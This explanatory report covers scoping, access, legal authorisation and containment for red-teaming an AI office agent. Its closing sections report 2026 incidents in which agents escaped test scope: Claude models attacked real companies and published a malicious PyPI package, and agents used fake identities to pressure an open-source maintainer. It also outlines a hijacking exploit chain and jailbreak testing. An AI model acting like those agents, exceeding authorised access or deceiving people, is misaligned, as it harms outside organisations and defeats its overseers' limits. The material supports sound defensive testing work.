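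The Code requires developers to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests competently. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods, though Charnock and colleagues in places call this period a requirement. A developer might defend a shorter period for a simple test, and an evaluator with a new method could ask for longer.

Under Appendix 3.5, developers that have signed the Code must use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as another that was on the market before the Code or whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The second is for a developer that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That developer must take the extra uncertainty into account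 when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Under the Code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The evaluator also needs relevant expertise and sound information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, the developer could collect the questions and train the model to pass the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) presents these provisions alongside the external testing of eight AI developers.

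None of this binds the office assistant's developer, because the chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models and not to the products built on them. Its drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. But under the Code, those companies should consider the software into which others may build their models, as far as they can foresee it. The Code also states that they may need to share information with the companies that build this software. A small company can cite this when it asks its laboratory for test results.

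### Two government institutes inside OpenAI's products

CAISI, a US government institute, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), this access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture. The team red-teamed the system later, after OpenAI had released it in July 2025.

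The team found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The flaws at first seemed useless because other protections prevented attackers from exploiting them. OpenAI says CAISI initially thought so, while CyberScoop says OpenAI's engineers did.

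CAISI then combined these traditional software flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the full chain succeeded about 50% of the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

OpenAI reports the success rate without the number of attempts, so it could be based on ten runs or a thousand. NIST has confirmed that CAISI worked with OpenAI to identify security issues, but the details here come from OpenAI.

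The exploit chain needed attacks on both the software and the model, which supports the earlier advice to hire testers who can do both. CAISI had early access to the product, but the team found the flaws after launch, when customers were already using it. The office assistant's developer should therefore ask for the attacks, as well as the introductory briefings, to take place before release.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did a different job with much deeper access. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and it continued through the launches of both that summer. OpenAI gave it:

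- prototypes of safeguard systems that the public had not seen;
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed;
- internal policy guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger;
- the ability to have particular safeguards switched off, so that it could test the others separately.

OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts and built special test configurations in response to what the testers found. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again.

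UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards for many different requests. It filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The reports led OpenAI to change its engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain the filters. End-to-end tests were especially useful because they exposed settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

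By the end of testing, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got a user of the public product banned. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start. The institute welcomed OpenAI's account and directed readers to it.

Deep access made UK AISI's work faster, but OpenAI notes that ordinary attackers would have found some of these failures much harder to reach, since they cannot read the monitor's reasoning or keep an account after repeated violations. A report from such a test should state which protections were off when each attack worked. Otherwise readers may mistake a weakness in one layer for a weakness in the whole product.

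### How this compares with an ordinary penetration test

Penetration testers of ordinary software also speak of black-, grey- and white-box tests. Black-box testers of the website where suppliers upload invoices might start with only its address. Grey-box testers might also get a supplier account and a network diagram, and white-box testers might get all of that plus the source code.

The usual argument for giving testers more access is that it saves paid hours. A real attacker can spend months working out how a system fits together, while a hired team may have two weeks. If mapping the system would take three days of a ten-day test, a team given a diagram and a working login can spend most of those three days on attacks instead.

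The office assistant's harness is ordinary code, so a tester who can read it can follow an invoice from the inbox to the payment tool and see where a check is missing. This works less well for the model, because nobody can read billions of weights as they would read a program. Testers with full internals still have to run experiments, and Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators typically need more time to make use of deeper model access. A company that gives its testers internals but leaves the schedule unchanged may gain little in return for the added risk.

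Deeper access gives better evidence when attacks fail. One successful hostile email proves that the assistant has a flaw, whatever the tester knew beforehand, but a hundred failed emails prove much less because they are only a tiny share of what a stranger could write. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box attacks have uncovered harmful behaviour that testers missed when they worked only with inputs and outputs. The white-box evidence comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it is not yet clear how much the methods would add on closed ones.

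White-box findings can also overstate the danger. If the assistant pays a stranger only after testers alter its activations, nobody has yet shown that an email could make it do the same, but testers have a reason to look for such an email. To learn how hard the product would be for an outsider to attack, a company still needs some tests run with only an outsider's access and with every filter and account ban switched on.

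### What deeper access can cost

Developers who open up a system to testers risk theft and leaks, and have to spend staff time. RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates types of access by the harm each could make possible. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix through three workshops in late 2025, and the full report draws on 39 experts. Google supported the project.

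| What the tester gets | Risks that RUSI rates high | How the harm could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Bypassing safeguards | Patterns in the model's refusals show how to get round them |
| Read access to internals | Theft; accidental exposure | Someone copies the weights, or leaves them in badly configured storage |
| Write access to internals, including fine-tuning | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; misuse; access that outlasts the test | Someone removes safety controls or plants a backdoor |
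| System prompts and settings | None | – |
| Training data and methods | Rebuilding the model; accidental exposure | The methods serve as a blueprint |
| Results of earlier tests | Accidental exposure | Sensitive findings leak |
| Tools and outside connections | Access that outlasts the test | A backdoor in a connected tool lets an attacker return |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the test | Attackers target valuable logins, and intrusions are hard to detect |

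The ratings describe what a dishonest or careless tester could do with the access, not how often testers are dishonest or careless. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are theoretical. But in February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, was leaked on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Those researchers were not hired testers working under a scope, so the case is more relevant to handing over copies of a model than to letting testers query one.

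Many of the safeguards are familiar from other security work. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, logs of each session, and environments that prevent testers from exporting anything. Testers can also use a model's internals through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risks and that evaluators are unlikely to leak information.

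Staff time is harder to avoid, because someone has to negotiate terms, prepare the environment and answer questions. UK AISI's tests required custom work by OpenAI and roughly weekly meetings for months. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, which would reduce the time spent on negotiation but not on engineering.

For the office assistant, the instructions and settings seem a reasonable place to start, because the matrix gives them no high ratings. The matrix has no row for source code, but many companies already show theirs to penetration testers under a confidentiality agreement. Reports of earlier tests need more care than they appear to, because they effectively list ways to attack the product. The company could let testers read unresolved findings on its own systems without keeping a copy.

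### What a company with a rented model cannot grant

The office assistant's developer controls the harness, so it can offer the instructions, tool definitions, source code, logs, and its own filters and documents. It can't offer the model's weights, activations or training data, because it doesn't have them. Nor can it offer a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, or the laboratory's internal test reports. It may not have the raw chain of thought either, if the laboratory gives customers only a summary. Some laboratories sell fine-tuning as a service, but if their filters stay in place, this is not the unfiltered fine-tuning of AL2.

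The company's permission may not be enough, even for tests from outside. The laboratory could mistake hostile prompts sent through the company's account for real abuse and suspend the account during the test. OpenAI switched off bans for UK AISI, but a small customer would have to ask for similar treatment in advance and might not get it.

The company can make up for part of this by testing the harness as if an attacker already controlled the model. Testers replace the model with a short script that sends the payment tool whatever requests they choose, such as a transfer to a stranger or a refund to an unknown account. If the payment code blocks every such request, the approved-supplier rule doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Testers need nothing from the laboratory to do this, and the results stay valid when the laboratory updates the model.

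That method cannot show how often a hostile email would succeed against the real model, or whether the model would misuse a permission it legitimately has. For example, the assistant might send a confidential attachment to an approved supplier, and the payment code would not stop it. Testers need the rented model itself to check for such failures. The company has to rely on the laboratory and whoever tested the model to find anything hidden in its training.

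### The lowest access that supports each claim

A developer should claim no more than the testers' access can support. The table assumes that the testers know which build they attacked. It gives Access Levels only where they fit. These levels describe access to frontier models and put the design of the harness at AL3, but a company that owns its harness can show it to testers from the start.

| Claim | Lowest access that supports it |
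|---|---|
| "A stranger can hijack this agent" | The agent as users see it; one confirmed success is enough |
| "These attacks succeeded in 3% of attempts" | The same, with time for enough repeated runs |
| "An outsider would find this attack difficult" | The same, with all filters and account bans active |
| "The software blocks payments outside the approved list" | Source code, and the ability to send requests straight to the payment tool |
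| "The agent follows company policy" | The working agent, its logs and the written policy |
| "The agent resists these attacks even if the filter fails" | A version with the filter off |
| "The agent recognised the attack and refused" | Logs and the raw chain of thought, which support the claim without proving it |
| "We found no sign of this dangerous capability" | AL1 for basic assurance; AL2 or AL3 if the release depends on the answer |
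| "Further training did not bring out the harmful behaviour" | Unfiltered fine-tuning (AL2) |
| "The developer's own tests were sound" | Full internal reports and transcripts (AL3) |
| "We searched the model's internals for a backdoor and found none" | Activations and other internals (AL3) |
| "Nobody can hijack this agent" | No level of access supports this |

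## Scope, authorisation and rules of engagement

Testers need permission to attack the office assistant as well as access to it. Without a signed scope, a penetration test may be a crime. The documents companies already use for testing ordinary software cover much of what an agent test needs, but they don't cover targets that the agent chooses itself.

### What an ordinary scope document contains

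Scarfone and colleagues describe an assessment plan that sets the boundaries of a test. Some companies add rules of engagement to the plan or use them in its place. The rules contain the same information and also authorise acts that company policy normally prohibits, such as breaking into a server.

The plan lists exclusions as well as targets. If a payroll database is too important to risk, for example, the plan should give its name and address so that testers don't have to guess. It should also state unambiguously which activities are prohibited, such as creating or changing files.

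Some methods need separate agreement. Under PTES, testers get written approval for any false story they will use to trick staff. They run stress tests, which can knock a service offline, on an identical copy of the live system. Some customers allow testing only outside the working day. The plan lists the network addresses the testers will attack from, so that administrators can tell the test from a real intrusion.

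PTES recommends an emergency contact list that includes all the testers, two technical staff at the customer and one business manager, with two ways of reaching each person at any hour. Scarfone and colleagues add that the plan should define what counts as an incident, say whether testing stops when one occurs, and name who can restart it.

Real data needs its own rules. Testers can often prove they had access to a file without opening it, for instance with a screenshot of the database structure and file permissions. If a test might expose card numbers, Scarfone and colleagues suggest moving it to a copy filled with false data. The plan also covers how testers store, send and delete whatever they collect. PTES makes one exception to the customer's control, which is that testers who find illegal material, such as child abuse images, tell the police first and take no direction from the customer.

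The two guides differ on who pays if a test crashes a system. PTES, which testers wrote, recommends that the customer agree in advance not to hold the testers liable, while the testers promise to take due care. Scarfone and colleagues, writing for organisations that commission tests, suggest that outside testers accept some of the risk and may have to pay for damage. The contract has to settle this, which is harder when an agent caused the damage.

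### What an agent test must add

ZwillGen sets test accounts, data boundaries, prohibited actions and stop conditions before it tests an agent, much as an ordinary tester would. But in some tests it deliberately lets the agent choose its own route, so the rules of engagement can't rely on a list of approved steps. They must specify which systems the agent can reach and which outcomes are unacceptable.

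The scope should state whether each tool is live, simulated or switched off. A tool's name is a poor guide to its risk. For example, an assistant can send data out through a browsing tool, which appears only to read, by including the data in the address of a page it requests.

The test accounts in the handover package need passwords that work nowhere else. The test should not use an employee's real mailbox, because the assistant could read messages from colleagues and customers who never agreed to take part. Scarfone and colleagues recommend giving each tester a separate account, which the customer closes when the test ends.

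Testers also need to know where they may plant hostile text. Brave's researchers demonstrated their attack on Comet with a Reddit comment, but a public forum is a bad place for repeated attacks by a hired team. Other people's assistants might read and obey them, and the forum's owner hasn't agreed to the test. Testers can avoid both problems by using pages that only the test build can open, on a domain the developer owns.

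Spending limits have to cover both the money the agent can move and the cost of running it. A cap on each run stops an agent stuck in a loop from using a great many tokens overnight, and a cap on the whole engagement prevents a dispute over the bill.

The parties should define a successful attack before testing starts. Suppose a malicious invoice causes the model to request a payment, but the payment code blocks it. The testers might count that as a success because the model followed the attacker's instructions, while the developer might count it as a failure because no money moved. The scope can define both results and require testers to record them separately. It also needs a category for harm that occurs without an attacker, such as the gym booking.

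### Who answers for the agent's own choices

Suppose the testers give the assistant a harmless task, and the assistant logs in to a real supplier's website. The testers didn't choose that site, and the developer didn't include it in the scope.

XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* uses the term "authorization drift" for an agent moving beyond the agreed scope without a person approving the step. XBOW sells AI agents that carry out penetration tests, so it writes about the agent as tester and has a product to promote. But its suggested contract terms also fit an agent under test. They assign responsibility for the agent's behaviour and include indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) for out-of-scope activity, harm to third parties, exposed data and failed safety controls.

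The contract can sensibly make each party answer for the controls it runs. If the developer supplied a test server with an open route to the internet, the developer pays for what the assistant did through it. If a tester opened that route without permission, the testing firm pays. Neither can then avoid responsibility by arguing that the assistant made the decision. However, the contract divides the cost only between these two companies, and the supplier whose website the assistant entered did not sign it and may still have a claim against either.

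XBOW also recommends that a person approve high-risk steps before an agent continues. ZwillGen has found that approval is often a weak boundary, because an agent can split a consequential action into steps that each look ordinary. Frequent approvals would also prevent testers from seeing what the agent chooses to do when nobody intervenes. For the office assistant, it makes more sense to let every action against simulated services run without approval, and to require approval only for a change that connects the test to something real.

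### A one-page scope for the office assistant

The scope below fits the earlier calendar, in which testing runs from nine to seven weeks before release. The figures are only examples, and the names of the testers and contacts would go in the signed copy.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a stranger or a malicious user can make the assistant pay, reveal or delete something it shouldn't, and whether it oversteps its instructions without an attacker |
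| Build | One frozen build, with a single identifier for the code, model version, instructions and tool settings |
| Testers | Three named people, each with a separate login |
| Hours | Weekdays, 09:00 to 18:00, for three weeks; no unattended runs |
| Methods | Hostile emails, attachments, web pages and stored memories; harmful user requests; code review; scripted requests sent straight to the payment tool |
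| Successful attack | The payment simulator accepts a payment that breaks the written payment rules, or a secret marker from a test mailbox reaches the testers' server |
| Blocked attack | The model requests the forbidden action, but the software stops it |
| Unprompted violation | With no hostile input, the assistant does something outside the written statement of what it may do |
| Spending | No real money; $20 of model use per run and $6,000 in total |
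| Data | Invented records only; testers delete their copies 30 days after the retest |
| Contacts | The head of security and a deputy, each with two phone numbers; either can stop the test |
| Changes | Only in writing, with both parties' signatures |

The asset list separates what testers may attack directly from what they may meet only as an imitation.

| Asset | Status | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Harness on the test server | In scope | Testers may read the code and attack any function, within the cloud provider's rules |
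| Rented model, reached through the assistant | In scope | Only after the laboratory agrees in writing |
| Mailboxes and accounts of two invented customers | In scope | Testers may try to reach one customer's data from the other's account |
| Memory and approval screen | In scope | Testers may plant false memories and misleading supplier names |
| Payments | Simulated only | A simulator records each request and returns a realistic answer |
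| Suppliers and outgoing mail | Simulated only | The test mail server delivers only to test mailboxes |
| Outside websites | Simulated only | Imitation pages on the developer's own domain carry all planted text |
| Connected accounting service | Simulated only | A stand-in holds invented invoices |
| Real customers, suppliers and staff mail | Forbidden | No contact, even to confirm a finding |
| Mail host's and cloud provider's own systems | Forbidden | Testers report a suspected flaw without trying to exploit it |
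| Laboratory's servers and other customers' accounts | Forbidden | The same |
| Public websites and forums | Forbidden | No logins, posts or planted text |

The testers stop the current run, preserve the logs and telephone a contact if:

- the assistant reaches, or tries to reach, an address outside the test list;
- real personal data or a working payment credential appears;
- the assistant obtains a login that nobody issued to it;
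- a run passes its spending limit, or logging fails;
- the laboratory, mail host or cloud provider sends a warning or suspends an account;
- the testers find signs of a real intruder;
- the assistant continues to act after a tester has told it to stop.

An attempt to reach an outside address is a reason to stop the run even if the network blocks it, since the next attempt might get through. The testers can resume only when a named contact has recorded what happened and approved the restart in writing. This may take ten minutes if the run only exceeded its budget. If the assistant reached a third party's system, the whole test should stop until the developer has closed the route and told the system's owner.

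The payment simulator won't show how the real bank connection handles a malformed or repeated request. The developer can check that separately, with the bank's consent, by replacing the model with a script that sends small payments between two accounts the company owns.

### Why other companies must also agree

The assistant can't work without several of the forbidden systems. The developer can't consent for their owners, as with a hosted website in an ordinary test. Scarfone and colleagues usually want the owners' written consent. They treat shared machines similarly. A cloud provider may keep many companies' data on one physical machine, so a tester who breaks out of one customer's area could land in another's. PTES therefore calls for a direct security contact at the provider.

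A tester who emails a hostile invoice to the assistant through a commercial mail host isn't attacking the host, but the message looks like fraud, and the host may block it or close the account. Scarfone and colleagues warn that tests over other companies' networks can look malicious to their security staff and may break their policies. The test mail server in the scope avoids this problem. A connected service such as the accounting package needs either a stand-in, as here, or permission from the company that runs it.

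Cloud providers have made permission easier to get. PTES still describes a request form that Amazon's customers had to complete before a scan. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests of customers' own resources on Azure in 2017, and Amazon did the same for a list of its cloud services in 2019. Under the standing rules that both adopted instead, a customer may test what it runs on the platform but may not attack the platform or other customers. The rules also restrict attempts to overload a service. The developer should check that the rules cover every service it uses and keep a dated copy with the contract. If it rents the model through a cloud provider, it may have to satisfy both the provider's terms and the laboratory's.

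Authorisation is often harder to get from the model supplier. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that leading companies' terms prohibited independent safety research, including jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security. Terms differ and change, and a paying customer may negotiate an exception. But the company can't assume that paying to use a model includes permission to attack it, and nearly every test in the scope above sends the model hostile text.

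The company should therefore write to the laboratory before it signs the testing contract. The letter would give the account and model version, the dates, the testers' names and the kinds of attack they plan. It would ask the laboratory to:

- confirm that the work does not breach its terms;
- leave the account open, or name someone who can restore it the same day;
- say whether it will store the test conversations or train on them;
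- say where to report a flaw that lies in the model.

If the laboratory refuses, the testers can still read the code and send scripted requests to the payment tool. They would have to leave out attacks on the rented model, and they should note this omission in their report.

### Computer-misuse law in outline

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime for people to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed their authorisation, in order to obtain information. It also lets some victims sue for their losses. A signed scope gives the tester authorisation, so a tester who goes outside it breaches the contract and may also break the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they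 were entitled to obtain. The Court left open whether a limit written only in a contract or policy can make part of a computer off limits.

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. The department can change this policy, which guides federal prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law. Because the policy concerns security research, someone who studies an agent's other harmful behaviour, such as the cancelled gym booking, may have trouble relying on it.

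Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to gain access that one knows to be unauthorised. The Act has no defence for well-meaning researchers. Access is lawful if someone entitled to control it consents, which is why the written scope matters so much in Britain.

Reform of the Act has moved slowly. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. In February 2026 MPs debated two proposals on the Act, one including a review of such a defence, and withdrew both after assurances from ministers, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. The government announced in the King's Speech in May that it would amend the Act through a National Security Bill.

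The planned defence appears to be very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relies on unnamed people briefed on the proposal, reports that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council and do the work personally. Only about 300 people, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce, hold that accreditation. The proposal leaves open whether work by an AI agent could count. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

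The reform would change little for an invited tester who stays within the scope, because they already have consent. It would probably not help if the office assistant entered an outside system during a test, since logging in to a website goes beyond scanning.

It is uncertain how courts would treat such an entry. The main offences in both countries depend on what a person intended or knew, so a tester who neither planned nor expected the agent's move has a better defence than a deliberate intruder. Civil claims for carelessness don't require that intent, and after the agent escapes of 2026 (covered in the next section), a developer would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Further laws may apply if servers are in other countries, and PTES makes each tester responsible for checking them. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in every penetration test, which seems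 especially wise when the target can act on its own.

### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

A researcher with no contract has to rely on whatever the company has promised the public. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to people who test in good faith within stated rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. To keep ordinary abusers from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

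Technical protection, meaning protection from account bans, matters because a ban can end a project without any lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Stanford HAI reported that Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven leading developers and found none that offered comprehensive protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

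Adoption since then has been partial. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report flaws in its systems, under rules it sets out for its bug bounty. HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard AI safe harbour in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised and take no legal action over it;
- grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service;
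- support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

HackerOne's legal protection for AI research is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. It also covers research on a model's unintended outputs and failures of its safeguards, which older promises about "security flaws" might not cover. HackerOne says that a company can't withdraw the protection retroactively and shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. But each customer has to switch the AI version on, whereas new programmes get the older version, for ordinary software, by default. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI version.

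The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it does not widen the programme's scope. The office assistant's developer could offer it for the harness, but could not extend it to the laboratory's model or the mail host. Companies can also write narrower promises. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research in nearly the same words as HackerOne, but requires researchers to avoid harm to IBM as well as to the public, and adds further conditions. A researcher may reasonably wonder whether an embarrassing finding would count as harm.

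A contract protects invited testers better than a public promise does. It names the people, systems, methods and dates, so testers don't have to prove later that a general phrase such as "good faith" covered a particular attack. The developer can't change it partway through without the testers' agreement. It can also require the developer to keep accounts open, supply a named contact and pay for the testers' legal defence, which public promises rarely do. In return, the testers usually accept secrecy, which an uninvited researcher might refuse.

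A company can use both. If it invites individual researchers before release, each can accept the same programme rules, which include a safe harbour. A promise to the general public does little for an unreleased product, because the public can't use it yet.

### What tests of live banks can teach

European banks already let testers attack their systems under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published in 2018. In these "threat-led" tests, the testers imitate the criminals or states most likely to attack a particular institution. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years.

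DORA requires the testers to attack live production systems. The bank's defenders don't know about the test, because it is meant to show whether they would notice a real attack. Only a small control team inside the bank knows. This team manages the risks, deals with the authority overseeing the test and can halt the work if it risks causing real damage. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so they can spend the remaining time on later stages of the attack.

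Testing on live systems is the feature least suited to an unreleased agent. A bank has to test the systems its customers already depend on, and any copy would lack some of their complications, including the staff who monitor them. The office assistant has no customers yet, so connecting it to real email and payment accounts would create a new risk. The developer could run a limited live test later, during the trial with invited customers, using accounts whose owners have agreed and payments too small to matter.

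The control team transfers more easily. For the office assistant, it might consist of the head of security, an engineer who can shut the agent down and someone who deals with the laboratory. Most of the other engineers should know about the test, because they have to keep the build frozen and answer questions. If the company has staff who watch for suspicious payments, it can avoid telling them when one attack will happen, to see whether they react.

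The right to halt a test is even more useful with AI agents than in a bank. Human testers can notice a problem and pause, but an agent may take several more actions in the time it takes to make a telephone call. Testers should therefore be able to stop a run themselves, and the software should stop it automatically when the agent breaks a fixed limit.

Leg-ups, where the control team helps testers past a step they can't complete, are also useful in tests of agents. If the testers have spent two days emailing the assistant without getting it to store a false account number, the control team can put the number in the assistant's memory and let them see whether it pays that account. The report must say that the testers had this help, or readers will think an outsider completed the whole attack unaided.

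DORA requires outside testers to have professional indemnity insurance, including against misconduct and negligence. The office assistant's developer should ask for the same and check that the policy covers damage the agent causes during a test, since the insurer may have considered only the testers' own mistakes.

Banks also depend on suppliers they don't control. DORA makes a bank responsible for securing a technology supplier's participation when the supplier's systems are in scope, and in some cases lets several banks run one pooled test of a shared supplier. Companies that rent the same model could ask its laboratory for a similar arrangement, with one agreed set of attacks and a report they all receive. No law obliges the laboratory to accept, but a joint request from twenty customers would be harder to ignore than one from the office assistant's developer alone.

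## Keeping the agent inside the test environment

The scope for the office assistant forbids contact with real suppliers and public websites. That rule doesn't protect them if the test server has internet access that the testers don't know about. In 2026 several developers learned that their agents had broken into real organisations during tests that should have stayed inside a simulation.

### Open connections in Irregular's tests

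Irregular, the testing firm whose customers disclosed these incidents, builds simulated company networks for frontier laboratories. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent must break into a machine on such a network and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude reached the internet through Irregular's environment and broke into three organisations. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the released versions.

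In four of the six runs, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it didn't stop.

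In another run, a document inside the simulation mentioned a software package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable, but it then wrongly concluded that its environment was simulated.

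In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Only the newest of the three models stopped, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from this because the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The caution is justified, since two of the models were involved in only one run each. Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the models were still trying to do what they had been asked. The open connection was an operational failure, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

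Anthropic later reported a fourth incident in tests built by the same partner. In a wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access and found nothing else as severe.

Other laboratories had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Semafor reported that Meta's models also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, Irregular also lists Google as a customer, but that doesn't show that a Google model was involved.

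### What caused the incidents

Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single scenario, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains what went wrong. Irregular had checked that the invented company name did not belong to a real company or website, but the check missed a little-known domain. The agents received the simulated target's name and internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed inside the test environment. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

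The matching name cannot explain all three of Anthropic's incidents, because each came from a different scenario and only one involved that name. All three involved the open connection.

Accounts differ on why the connection was open. Anthropic and OpenAI call it a misconfiguration. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully aligned. If so, an engineer who compared the environment with Irregular's design might have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, someone would also have had to compare the design with what the developer believed and had told its model.

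The full number of incidents remains unclear. The Record noted that Irregular's account did not give a total.

In the separate Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated internal test. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to assess the models' behaviour. A check for open connections might have prevented the Irregular incidents, but tests of agents that can break through a closed boundary also need further barriers behind the first.

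### When testers leave the internet on

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people misusing the models for hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

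Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

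These figures imply that Mythos 5 left the scope in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. They don't reliably predict how often either model would do so again, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. Live internet access therefore made the measurements less reliable, as well as putting outsiders at risk.

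The test showed that an agent could try to deceive a real person without being told to, but it could not establish whether the agent knew the person was real. The institute describes its evidence on this point as mixed.

The institute had also made the task harder than it intended. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to leave the scope to succeed. But agents also left the scope in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

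### Instructions do not contain an agent

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly explained what was in scope. The British runs suggest that clear instructions would help less than Anthropic hopes. OpenAI reports that the agents in those runs had a list of the networks they could attack and the names of several systems they could not. But nobody had told them how they could use the internet, so the runs don't show how agents respond to complete instructions.

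Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says in TechTarget's *AI agent security* that "instruction is not containment". Tests by the AI Security Institute also give reason to doubt that instructions are enough. Every model it tested for cheating, which includes completing a task by unauthorised means, tried to cheat.

Developers should still give the agent accurate instructions. In Irregular's tests, the false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

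### What a fully simulated test can show

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The test ran entirely in simulation, and Astra engaged in these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, summarises independent tests described in OpenAI's documentation. In those simulations, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without a human granting it.

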